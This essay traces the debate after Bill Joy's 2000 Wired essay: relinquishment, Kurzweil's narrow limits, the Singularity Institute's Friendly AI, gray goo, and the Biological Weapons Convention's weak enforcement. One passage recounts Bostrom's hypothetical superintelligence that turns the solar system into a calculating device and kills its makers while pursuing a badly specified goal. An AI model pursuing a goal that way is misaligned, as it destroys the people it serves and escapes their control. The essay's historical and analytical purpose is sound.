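# Relinquishment or Friendly AI: the dispute that followed Bill Joy's 2000 warning about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

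## Background: the three technologies and the people who argued about them

Around 2000, a small circle of engineers, futurists and philosophers began to argue about what people should do with a technology that could end humanity. The argument reached a wide public with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) as the dangerous fields. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

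Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered that only narrow limits on specific dangerous designs were workable. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded three months after the essay appeared, answered that nobody could stop artificial intelligence, so the responsible course was to build a benevolent AI first. The dispute was over whether people should stop a technology that could end humanity, limit it, or make sure that someone who means well builds it first.

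### What G, N and R meant in 2000

Genetics meant genetic engineering, by far the most advanced of the three technologies. Joy noted that the US Department of Agriculture had already approved about 50 engineered crops, and that more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life. He worried more that the same techniques would let an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory make a "White Plague". He took the name from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively.

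That was fiction, but a laboratory case soon followed. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes how Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice but instead produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans. Bostrom was concerned that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier, and that the researchers had quickly published their result openly.

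The word "nanotechnology" has changed meaning since the engineer Eric Drexler popularised it with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for molecule-sized machines that build things atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the 2006 anniversary edition, Drexler recalled that researchers working on fine particles, thin coatings and small transistors then found that their work attracted more interest under the same label. The label now covers carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, none of these allows the programmable manufacture of large objects.

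The nanotechnology in GNR meant Drexler's molecular machines, which nobody had built. Joy had doubted the idea for most of the 1990s, after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy then thought that a breakthrough to Drexler's machines was quite likely within 20 years.

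Artificial intelligence came into the dispute as part of robotics, which included machines more intelligent than people. Joy thought such a machine possible by 2030. He had expected improvements in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010, but he now thought molecular electronics might extend them for another 30 years. By 2030, machines would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough computing power for the thinking robots that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted. The weak step in this argument is the one from computing power to intelligence. Joy half conceded this when he wrote that in all his years of designing software and processors, he had never had the feeling that he was designing an intelligent machine.

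### Self-replication, with numbers

Joy grouped these fields together because each could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. A country that wants a second nuclear bomb must find more of the rare material and repeat the work, while a replicator copies itself using the materials around it. A small group that makes one replicator has therefore in effect made as many as those materials can supply.

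Drexler had worked through the arithmetic in 1986, in a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), their survey of the field. He assumed a molecular machine that handles a million atoms per second and copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. Because every copy also makes copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be $2^{36}$ machines, a little over 68 billion. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in the same time.

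A machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds at a million atoms per second must contain about a billion atoms. If the atoms are carbon, it weighs roughly $2 \times 10^{-17}$ kg. After ten hours, the 68 billion machines would together weigh only one to two milligrams, and an onlooker would have seen next to nothing. They would reach a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day".

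This kind of doubling stops when the raw material runs out. Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of chemicals, so it can copy itself only until those chemicals are used up. A replicator could threaten the world outside the bottle only if it could use what is there, such as soil, leaves and sunlight. Whether it could do so is an engineering question that can't be settled by calculating how fast it doubles.

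Self-replication also fits some of the three technologies better than others. Living things already copy themselves, so genetic engineers don't have to create that ability. Molecular replicators were still only theoretical. For robots, Joy relied on an inference, that from one intelligent robot it is "only a small step to a robot species", and on a fictional example, the Borg, the half-mechanical hive of *Star Trek*. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, writers had voiced the same fear in every decade since the 1910s. But the danger from artificial intelligence hardly depends on copying. In Bostrom's scenario, a single machine is enough if it is far more intelligent than people and has the wrong goals.

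### Assemblers and gray goo

Drexler called his molecular builder an assembler. It would bring molecules together at chosen places and bond them, using physical force to supply any energy the reaction needed. Ordinary chemistry leaves molecules to meet in solution. Drexler said that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. Freitas and Merkle point this out to correct some readers who thought assemblers could make anything, and add that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading. But assemblers could build more assemblers, which is why they caused concern.

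Joy wrote that assemblers might bring very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and the restoration of extinct species. The ability that made these benefits possible also made assemblers dangerous. Drexler imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, that would crowd out real vegetation, and tough artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. Freitas and Merkle prefer "global ecophagy", which roughly means eating the whole environment. Joy stressed that a simple laboratory accident could set it off.

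Drexler came to think that this picture had done great harm. He had written in 1986 that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials, and so would be harmless in the wild. After further study, he concluded that manufacturing didn't require tiny self-replicating machines at all. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described desktop-scale factories, which he considered far simpler and more efficient. Joy went back to *Engines of Creation* seven years after *Nanosystems* appeared, and he passed the older picture on to the readers of *Wired*.

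In June 2004 Drexler made the point again in a paper with Chris Phoenix, which the Foresight Institute announced in a press release, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Michael Crichton had already used the idea of runaway replicators in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which, as University of Toronto Magazine summarises it, swarms of tiny evolving robots infect people. Drexler, who has a stake in the matter, says such images led American research officials to treat molecular manufacturing as taboo for a decade.

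The correction makes an accident much harder to imagine, because nobody who only wants to manufacture things has a reason to keep a free-living replicator in the laboratory. It does little to rule out someone building one as a weapon, and even *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, acknowledged that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. Bostrom drew the same distinction when he ranked sudden routes to extinction roughly by how probable he thought they were, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental gray goo sixth.

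Whether anyone could build such machinery remained an open question. A committee of the US National Research Council examined Drexler's designs in 2006 and concluded, as Drexler quotes it, that properties such as speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Drexler considered the report a milestone, though the committee claimed very little in that sentence.

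### Existential risk and Friendly AI

Bostrom's paper also supplied the term that later writers used for the whole class of danger, "existential risk". He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at the category by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole would recover from it.

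Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires a very large harm but little evidence that it could happen. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people in charge had some reason at the time to doubt that it was safe. By this standard, a machine that nobody has built, and that may turn out to be impossible, is an existential risk as long as nobody can rule it out. Anyone who thinks the whole dispute was about science fiction will want to reject this standard.

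Bostrom's fourth entry was "badly programmed superintelligence". In this scenario, people ask a machine far more intelligent than themselves to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its makers gave it a goal and left out everything else they cared about, not out of malice.

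The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for its proposed remedy, an AI designed to have goals that are benevolent towards humans. "Friendly" describes the AI's goals, not its manners. These goals are meant to make the AI safe, whereas guarding a dangerous machine would leave its goals unchanged.

### The parties

Bill Joy (born 1954) was an unlikely person to call for a halt. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped to found Sun and designed microprocessors, and he told his readers he was not a Luddite. Ray Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind. In the autumn of 1998 he met Joy in a hotel bar and gave him part of his forthcoming book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with machines. Kurzweil put humanity's chance of surviving at "better than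 even", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Drexler had started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for advanced technologies, especially nanotechnology. The Extropians were a transhumanist group, meaning they wanted people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Much of the debate took place on their mailing list, whose contributors included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a philosopher who later worked at Oxford.

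Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, 20 years old when Joy's essay came out. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) he set out how to reach what he called the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. His method was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. Unlike Joy, he expected the hard part to be brilliant programming rather than raw computing power. He nevertheless aimed to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates in order to finish before nanotechnological war could destroy humanity, not because he thought them the most likely. The plan called for a nonprofit to organise the work, and in July 2000 the Singularity Institute formed around him. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

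Despite their quarrel, these people had much in common. Joy took his picture of intelligent machines largely from Kurzweil and Moravec and his gray goo from Drexler, and he had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989. Yudkowsky's deadline came from the same fear of nanotechnology. All of them thought the machines were possible and might well arrive within a few decades. Doubters had no reason to choose between stopping, limiting and building first. They included the philosopher John Searle, who argued with Kurzweil in that hotel bar, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who denounced Drexler's assemblers as impossible.

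### Timeline, 1986 to 2008

- **1986:** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- **1992:** Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes molecular manufacturing in desktop-scale factories.
- **Autumn 1998:** Joy meets Kurzweil.
- **1999:** Yudkowsky writes the first version of *The Plan to Singularity*.
- **April 2000:** *Wired* publishes Joy's essay.
- **July 2000:** The Singularity Institute begins work.
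- **2001:** Bostrom completes the first version of *Existential Risks*, which a journal publishes the next year.
- **June 2004:** Drexler and Phoenix publish their paper on manufacturing without runaway replicators.
- **2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*. Scientists publish the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus.
- **2008:** Bostrom and Milan Ćirković bring out the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a chapter by Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence as both a danger and a remedy.

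## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy told much of his essay as autobiography, from the science fiction he read as a boy to the hotel bar where he met Kurzweil, and never set out his argument in order. He argued, roughly, that individuals would soon be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The companies producing that knowledge had strong reasons to keep going, and nobody could undo a mistake that copied itself. Neither escaping into space nor building defences would help. He concluded that people must give up the dangerous technologies, along with some of the knowledge behind them.

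### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy contrasted GNR with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large operations. Joy expected GNR to remove these obstacles because people would need only knowledge, not big facilities or rare materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In an interview with Joel Garreau of *The Washington Post*, which Greg A (2000) copied to the SL4 mailing list, Joy said the problem would be "rogue individuals", not rogue states.

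In July 2000, *Wired* devoted its letters page, *Rants & Raves*, to Joy's essay. The historian George Dyson pointed out there that people could already order DNA over the phone for a dollar a base. He guessed that a few credit cards and supplier accounts might soon be enough to create a designer organism.

Joy next argued that the profit motive would make GNR hard to stop. Governments had mostly developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR almost alone. Each advance would be a sensible product, so there would be no obvious point at which to stop, and nobody would make money by publicising the dangers. Joy thought the atomic bomb showed how hard it is to stop even without a profit motive. The physicists at Los Alamos set out to beat Hitler to the bomb but carried on after Germany surrendered. Their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that the United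 Nations ought to be founded with knowledge of atomic weapons. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that the project had too much momentum, with the first test so close.

That test was at least a large and difficult last step, and everyone involved knew it was coming. Joy warned that the breakthrough to self-replication, by contrast, might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had, and that nobody could then recall the replicators. In 25 years of work on computer networks, he had seen out-of-control copying disable a machine or take down a network, but nothing worse. He told Garreau that recalling a physical replicator would be about as easy as eradicating all the mosquitoes.

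Joy thought that ideas spread in much the same way. Unlike uranium, which has to be mined, an idea can be copied by anyone. Once a dangerous method is published, it is too late to relinquish it, so he wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as the making of weapons. The reasoning is coherent, but it left him with little to offer on genetic engineering, where much had already been published.

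Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. He did not explain how Leslie had reached that figure, but a footnote added that it would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the "doomsday argument", which holds that we should be reluctant to think of ourselves as exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Joy himself gave dates of roughly 2020 for assemblers and 2030 for intelligent robots. The first date has passed without anyone building an assembler.

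The opening pages raise a rather different worry, which Joy had come across in a passage in Kurzweil's book. The passage described people letting machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

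This part drew the press's attention. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation when Joy's main concern was self-replication. The complaint is fair, because Kaczynski's scenario involves no accident, terrorist or replicator, and nothing Joy went on to propose would prevent it.

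### Why not escape, or build shields?

Joy considered two alternatives before he arrived at relinquishment. One, supported by people he took seriously, was to colonise the galaxy as soon as possible, using probes that would copy themselves as they travelled from star to star. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be the majority, and whether the colonists would take their problems with them. He did not raise the further objection that self-replicating probes were among the technologies he wanted to give up.

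His case against defensive shields matters more for the later dispute. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would serve as an immune system for the biosphere against dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since nothing could prevent it from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. He gave this argument only one sentence, but he presumably reasoned that a shield able to catch a fast replicator anywhere on Earth would have to be everywhere, act without human approval, and be strong enough to destroy whatever it identified as a threat. If it made a mistake, it would be a more dangerous replicator than the one it was built to stop.

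He also compared the idea with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted Arthur C. Clarke's view that a local defence might stop all but a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. The same failure rate would be worse with replicators, because a single one that got through might cause a catastrophe.

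Joy then extended the objection to genetic engineering and robotics, in a single paragraph and without examples. He wrote that these technologies were too powerful to shield against "in the time frame of interest", and that the side effects of trying would be at least as dangerous as the threat. For genetics this is hard to accept. Vaccines and laboratories that spot outbreaks early are shields against disease, and neither is likely to damage the biosphere. The argument also depends on Joy's time frame. If assemblers are 60 years away rather than 20, people have much longer to work out a safe defence.

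After ruling out escape and shields, Joy called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see". This argument by elimination depended on his having considered all the options, but he never considered whether people could build a benevolent AI, either to make intelligent machines safe or to protect humanity from the other two technologies. He came closest in a footnote listing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that require a robot not to harm humans, to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority. He attached the footnote to Moravec's suggestion that people should pass laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice", but did not say whether such rules could work.

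At least one reader, a consultant named Ian Kahn, wrote to *Wired* to propose adding Asimov's later "Zeroth Law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole, "assuming such ethical constraints are possible". Joy had good reason to doubt that anyone could program benevolence correctly at the first attempt. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, without success, and he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. But he was writing about the robotic future in general, so his readers could propose a benevolent AI without having to answer this objection.

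### How Joy hoped to enforce it

Joy drew hope from the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally because they would take enormous effort to create but little to copy, and most countries later joined a treaty against them. He wanted governments to give up nuclear weapons next and so build a habit of relinquishing. He thought cutting the world's stock to 100 warheads would be enough to remove the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons.

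Joy proposed inspections for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would need to examine computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to disclose work they normally keep secret, and would presumably get new forms of protection for their intellectual property in return. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and would blow the whistle on colleagues when necessary, even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. Joy linked this code to a call by Hans Bethe, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He named no inspecting agency or penalties, and did not say which research people should give up.

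Joy recognized that the main difficulty was verification, which he wrote becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Verification had been fairly easy in 1945 because civil and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, instruments could detect radioactivity, and tests were hard to hide. GNR technologies, he conceded, "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", which by his own rule makes them close to the worst case for an inspector. For example, a laboratory that studies how a virus evades the immune system may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, and much of the work will use the same equipment and methods either way.

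Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) because an attacker would need no large plant or rare material. This also makes relinquishment harder to verify, since those are what weapons inspectors look for. If knowledge is enough to build a weapon, inspectors have to monitor what people know and what they do in small rooms. Joy accepted that this would mean a loss of privacy and freedom of action, and expected strong resistance. The oath and whistleblowing he proposed would help only where the dangerous person has colleagues. They would not stop Joy's example, the vengeful biologist in *The White Plague*, who works alone.

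Joy was less confident in interviews than in print. He told the reporter Markoff (2000) that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop them, Joy began to talk about Sun's struggle to be an ethical innovator, got as far as "We are tool builders", and then said "I'm trailing off here".

### The reception in 2000

Garreau's preview appeared on March 12, 2000, and Markoff's report followed a day later. Joy told Garreau that he meant his warning to recall Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and other journalists took up the comparison. The warning was news partly because it came from Joy. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) noted that he had last drawn wide press attention two years earlier, when he promoted Sun's new networking technology.

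Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, was unimpressed. He told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that the most common was that the next generation of technology would be really different and really scary.

*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. A contributor to the Extropians' mailing list, in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), had expected them to criticise Joy harshly, as the list had done, and was disappointed that most were generally favourable. The letters are weak evidence of wider opinion, since the magazine that chose them had also put Joy on its cover. Many of the writers also praised him for raising the subject without saying whether they would relinquish anything. Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, wrote only that maybe people should spend more time thinking about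 the issues.

Those who did discuss relinquishment mostly objected to how it would be enforced. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, saw no chance of a consensus unless a disaster came first, and concluded that only a global totalitarian regime could seriously delay the technologies. John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought a worldwide police state would be no more effective than the war on drugs. He expected secret laboratories to carry on, leaving everyone else unprepared when one of them succeeded. The novelist Vernor Vinge said that a ban is probably a bad one if its enforcers must keep the forbidden technology to enforce it.

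A letter from Jim Clark, the founder of Netscape, anticipated the Singularity Institute's argument. Clark doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt a line of research, so he suggested it might be best if "a more enlightened group" made the dangerous discoveries before someone with bad intentions did. His example was the atomic bomb, since Einstein had worried that the Germans would build it if the Americans did not. Joy had used the same history to show how a race starts and why nobody stops it once it has begun.

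The physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist Larry Smarr offered Joy a better precedent than he had found himself. Dyson pointed to the moratorium of 1975–76, when biologists held back from some experiments on DNA. Smarr recalled the meeting at Asilomar in California where the biologists had agreed on rules for containment. He said the danger was remote and the precautions expensive, but the public came to trust the biologists and their field flourished. Dyson thought that regulation depended on such trust between people with opposing views, and that Joy's article was more likely to build distrust.

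The parties also argued in person in April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Merkle were among the speakers. Joy talked mainly about disease. He argued that if people could engineer deadly pathogens in a basement, only a few of the world's millions of disturbed people would have to do it.

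Joy also suggested strict liability, which would make companies pay for any harm they caused, whether or not they were at fault. In a footnote to the essay, he had quoted David Forrest's argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology. If so, strict liability would amount to relinquishing nanotechnology.

Merkle trusted a design he called the broadcast architecture. Its replicators would not carry a full set of instructions and would have to receive them from outside, so they could not multiply out of control on their own. An audience member objected that a machine that accepts broadcast instructions can also accept bad ones. This objection matters much more if the danger is sabotage than if it is an accident.

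### Had Joy left society out?

Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected judging technologies in advance. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that he and his colleagues had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The US defence research agency had started the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both turned out to matter because they let people share information, which nobody had built them to do. He doubted that people could say even now whether cars had been good for society on balance. He also argued that faster chips would not make machines smarter, just as "if you move your arms faster you won't get brighter". He wanted to wait for evidence of danger that went beyond imagination, and to stop if the danger became imminent.

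Dertouzos was right that inventors are poor judges of how people will use their inventions. But someone who can't foresee a technology's good uses can't rule out terrible ones either. His advice to wait works only if people get a warning while they can still act on it, and Joy denied that they would with replicators.

Kurzweil made part of this reply, although he too rejected Joy's remedy. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters, he and Dertouzos agreed that broad relinquishment was wrong but disagreed about nearly everything else. Kurzweil thought Dertouzos's scepticism about the dangers was shortsighted. He argued that software viruses already copied themselves and did damage without being very intelligent, and that engineered biological viruses would soon follow. He also argued that people don't need to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger when "every college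 biotechnology lab" can make a self-replicating pathogen.

Dertouzos answered that technology is like an axe, which can build a house or behead an enemy. He argued that the ratio of good uses to evil ones follows the ratio of good people to evil people, which stays about the same throughout history. He may be right about the ratio, but that does not answer Joy, because even if only one person in a million would commit mass murder, that person could kill far more people with a virus than with an axe.

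John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, first published a more developed objection within weeks of Joy's essay. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision because he looked at technology by itself and missed the governments, courts, markets and protesters who slow it down or change its direction. They thought he also made a mistake common among futurists, who count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the other steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first. In their view, going from a simulated nanomachine to a runaway one was a very large step, and so was going from a self-copying molecule to a robot species.

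Brown and Duguid's main historical evidence was nuclear power. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their argument, quoted a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive the family car. In 1974 experts still expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but when it ended there were about 100. Genetically modified food ran into similar trouble in only a few years. Protesters and regulators in Europe delayed it, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions after the corn contaminated other crops.

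These examples show that people can slow an industry. They apply less to Joy's "rogue individuals", who have no customers to boycott them and no licence to lose. Brown and Duguid answered this concern by arguing that replication depends on surroundings. An Australasian seaweed was spreading across the sea floor off France and California because it had found a friendly habitat without predators. Merkle told them that artificial replicators worked only in "carefully controlled artificial environments", so whoever controls the environment can control the replicator. This is a strong point about nanotechnology, and it fits Drexler's machine, which must stop when its bottle of chemicals runs out.

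The argument is much weaker for disease, because a pathogen's environment is people. Brown and Duguid argued that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys its own hosts and dies out, and that people can organise against one that doesn't. But natural selection puts this limit on viruses that last, and someone who designs a virus as a weapon may not care whether it lasts. Brown and Duguid accepted that a release could do grave damage but thought it would probably not end humanity.

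Brown and Duguid were most dismissive about robots. At a conference at MIT in 2000, experts had collectively given a rating of zero out of five to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. Brown and Duguid agreed, arguing that machines could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. That was a reasonable description of the machines of 2000, but it now looks like a poor reason for expecting no danger.

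They also worried about overreaction, a concern that applies directly to Joy's proposed inspections. Thomas Malthus had calculated that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. The population grew sixfold and farming kept pace, but his calculation had already helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. A government that believed Joy's forecast might likewise treat civil liberties as dispensable.

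Their remedy was closer to Joy's than they acknowledged. They described his as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work, and called instead for new institutions, without saying what these would look like. But the international inspectorate Joy proposed for GNR would itself be a large new institution. They also thanked Joy for his warning, because a society that hears a warning can act to prove it wrong.

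### What Joy said afterwards

Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that by the autumn of 2000 Joy was speaking about the dangers at least once a week, but still had few practical approaches to offer beyond relinquishment. Joy was also describing relinquishment more mildly. At the Pop!Tech conference he said that people had misread him as wanting to ban some kinds of research, and that he was simply calling for a return to common sense. Yet he had written that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and it is hard to see how they could do that without stopping some research.

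At a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University around the same time, Joy instead called for restricting the information that individuals can access. This proposal fits his fear of lone attackers better than inspecting companies does, since it would let professional laboratories continue their work. According to the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil told the same meeting that preventing the catastrophe Joy feared would mean stopping practically all technological development and would probably require a militaristic state.

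Joy and Kurzweil were still debating in December 2001, when they recorded the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), a discussion of whether to embrace the future Joy had warned about or try to stop it. Joy left Sun in September 2003. He was still worried when *Wired* interviewed him that year for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, in which Reiss's introduction called the 2000 essay "a Cassandra cry". In 2005 he and Kurzweil criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, a far narrower target than a whole field of research. He later gave a TED talk, which Danaylov (2010) summed up in *Bill Joy At TED* as "we can't pick the future but we can steer it".

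Joy later invested in clean technology at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which he has since left. More recently he looked back on his career in a talk at Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond". *50 Years of Advancements*, the Lifeboat Foundation's announcement of the talk, lists the future of AI among his subjects and describes him as an investor in the AI company Nodra and an unpaid adviser to it. He does not seem to have taken a prominent public position in recent years on whether people should give up developing AI.

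## The biological weapons ban, Joy's model of relinquishment

As proof that people could give up a dangerous technology, Joy cited the American abandonment of biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". The United States gave up a substantial programme, which its army had run since the Second World War. The army had built up stocks and, in the 1960s, tested the weapons over large areas of the Pacific. But the treaty that followed had no inspectors, and one of its main sponsors broke it on an enormous scale.

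### What Nixon gave up

President Richard Nixon announced the decision on November 25, 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The United States would therefore renounce all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and confine its programme to defence. He also backed a British draft for an international ban, which until then only Canada had supported. CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out that Nixon reversed the usual order, in which governments negotiate a treaty before they disarm.

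Nixon gave up much less on chemical weapons. The United States promised only not to use them first, and it kept its arsenal to deter others and to retaliate. The difference suggests that Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because the army had little use for them. Diseases act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Joy said the government gave up the weapons because others could easily copy them once they existed. Nixon did not mention this in his announcement, but the biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, had made much the same argument to the administration. It's hard to say how much this argument influenced the decision. If it was the main reason, the case is a good precedent for GNR, but the precedent is weak if the government gave up the weapons because they were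 not much use, since nobody thinks genetic engineering is useless.

Nixon also gave up less knowledge than Joy's argument requires. Kissinger's directive to the departments, which the State Department's Office of the Historian publishes as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to develop a defence, so American scientists could go on studying how an attack might work. Nixon's first decision also left the status of toxins, which are poisons made by living things, unclear. The army asked whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons, and Nixon renounced them too in February 1970.

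### A treaty about purposes, without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons. The new treaty also banned possession, which is why Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, call it a true disarmament treaty.

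In the convention's first article, reprinted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Analysts call this test, which the article uses instead of a list of forbidden germs, the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie from the negotiations in Geneva, explains that the ban therefore automatically covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, whatever science makes possible.

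The same wording makes the ban hard to enforce. A dangerous culture in a laboratory does not prove a violation, because it may be there for vaccine research. The inspector has to know what the scientists intend to do with it and whether they have more than they need. The article also forbids states to develop and make the weapons but does not cover research, so it does not stop them from learning how to make the weapons.

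The treaty provides for no inspectors. According to Asia Times' *nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), the original British proposal included on-site inspections, but Britain and the United States dropped them in 1971 because the Soviet Union would not sign otherwise. That account probably overstates what they gave up, since the British draft of 1969 relied more on UN investigations of complaints than on routine visits. According to the weapons analyst Cross (2021), American officials had doubted that Moscow would accept on-site checks. The American negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

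Members instead had a duty to consult one another about problems and to cooperate with any investigation that the UN Security Council opened, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit. The Soviet Union could use its Security Council veto to block any investigation of itself.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it was also expanding its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Estimates of how many people the whole programme employed at its height, including those in the military's own laboratories, range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000.

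The outside world got its first strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but could not prove it, and some Western scientists believed the Soviet explanation. Meselson found it plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant at the time of the leak.

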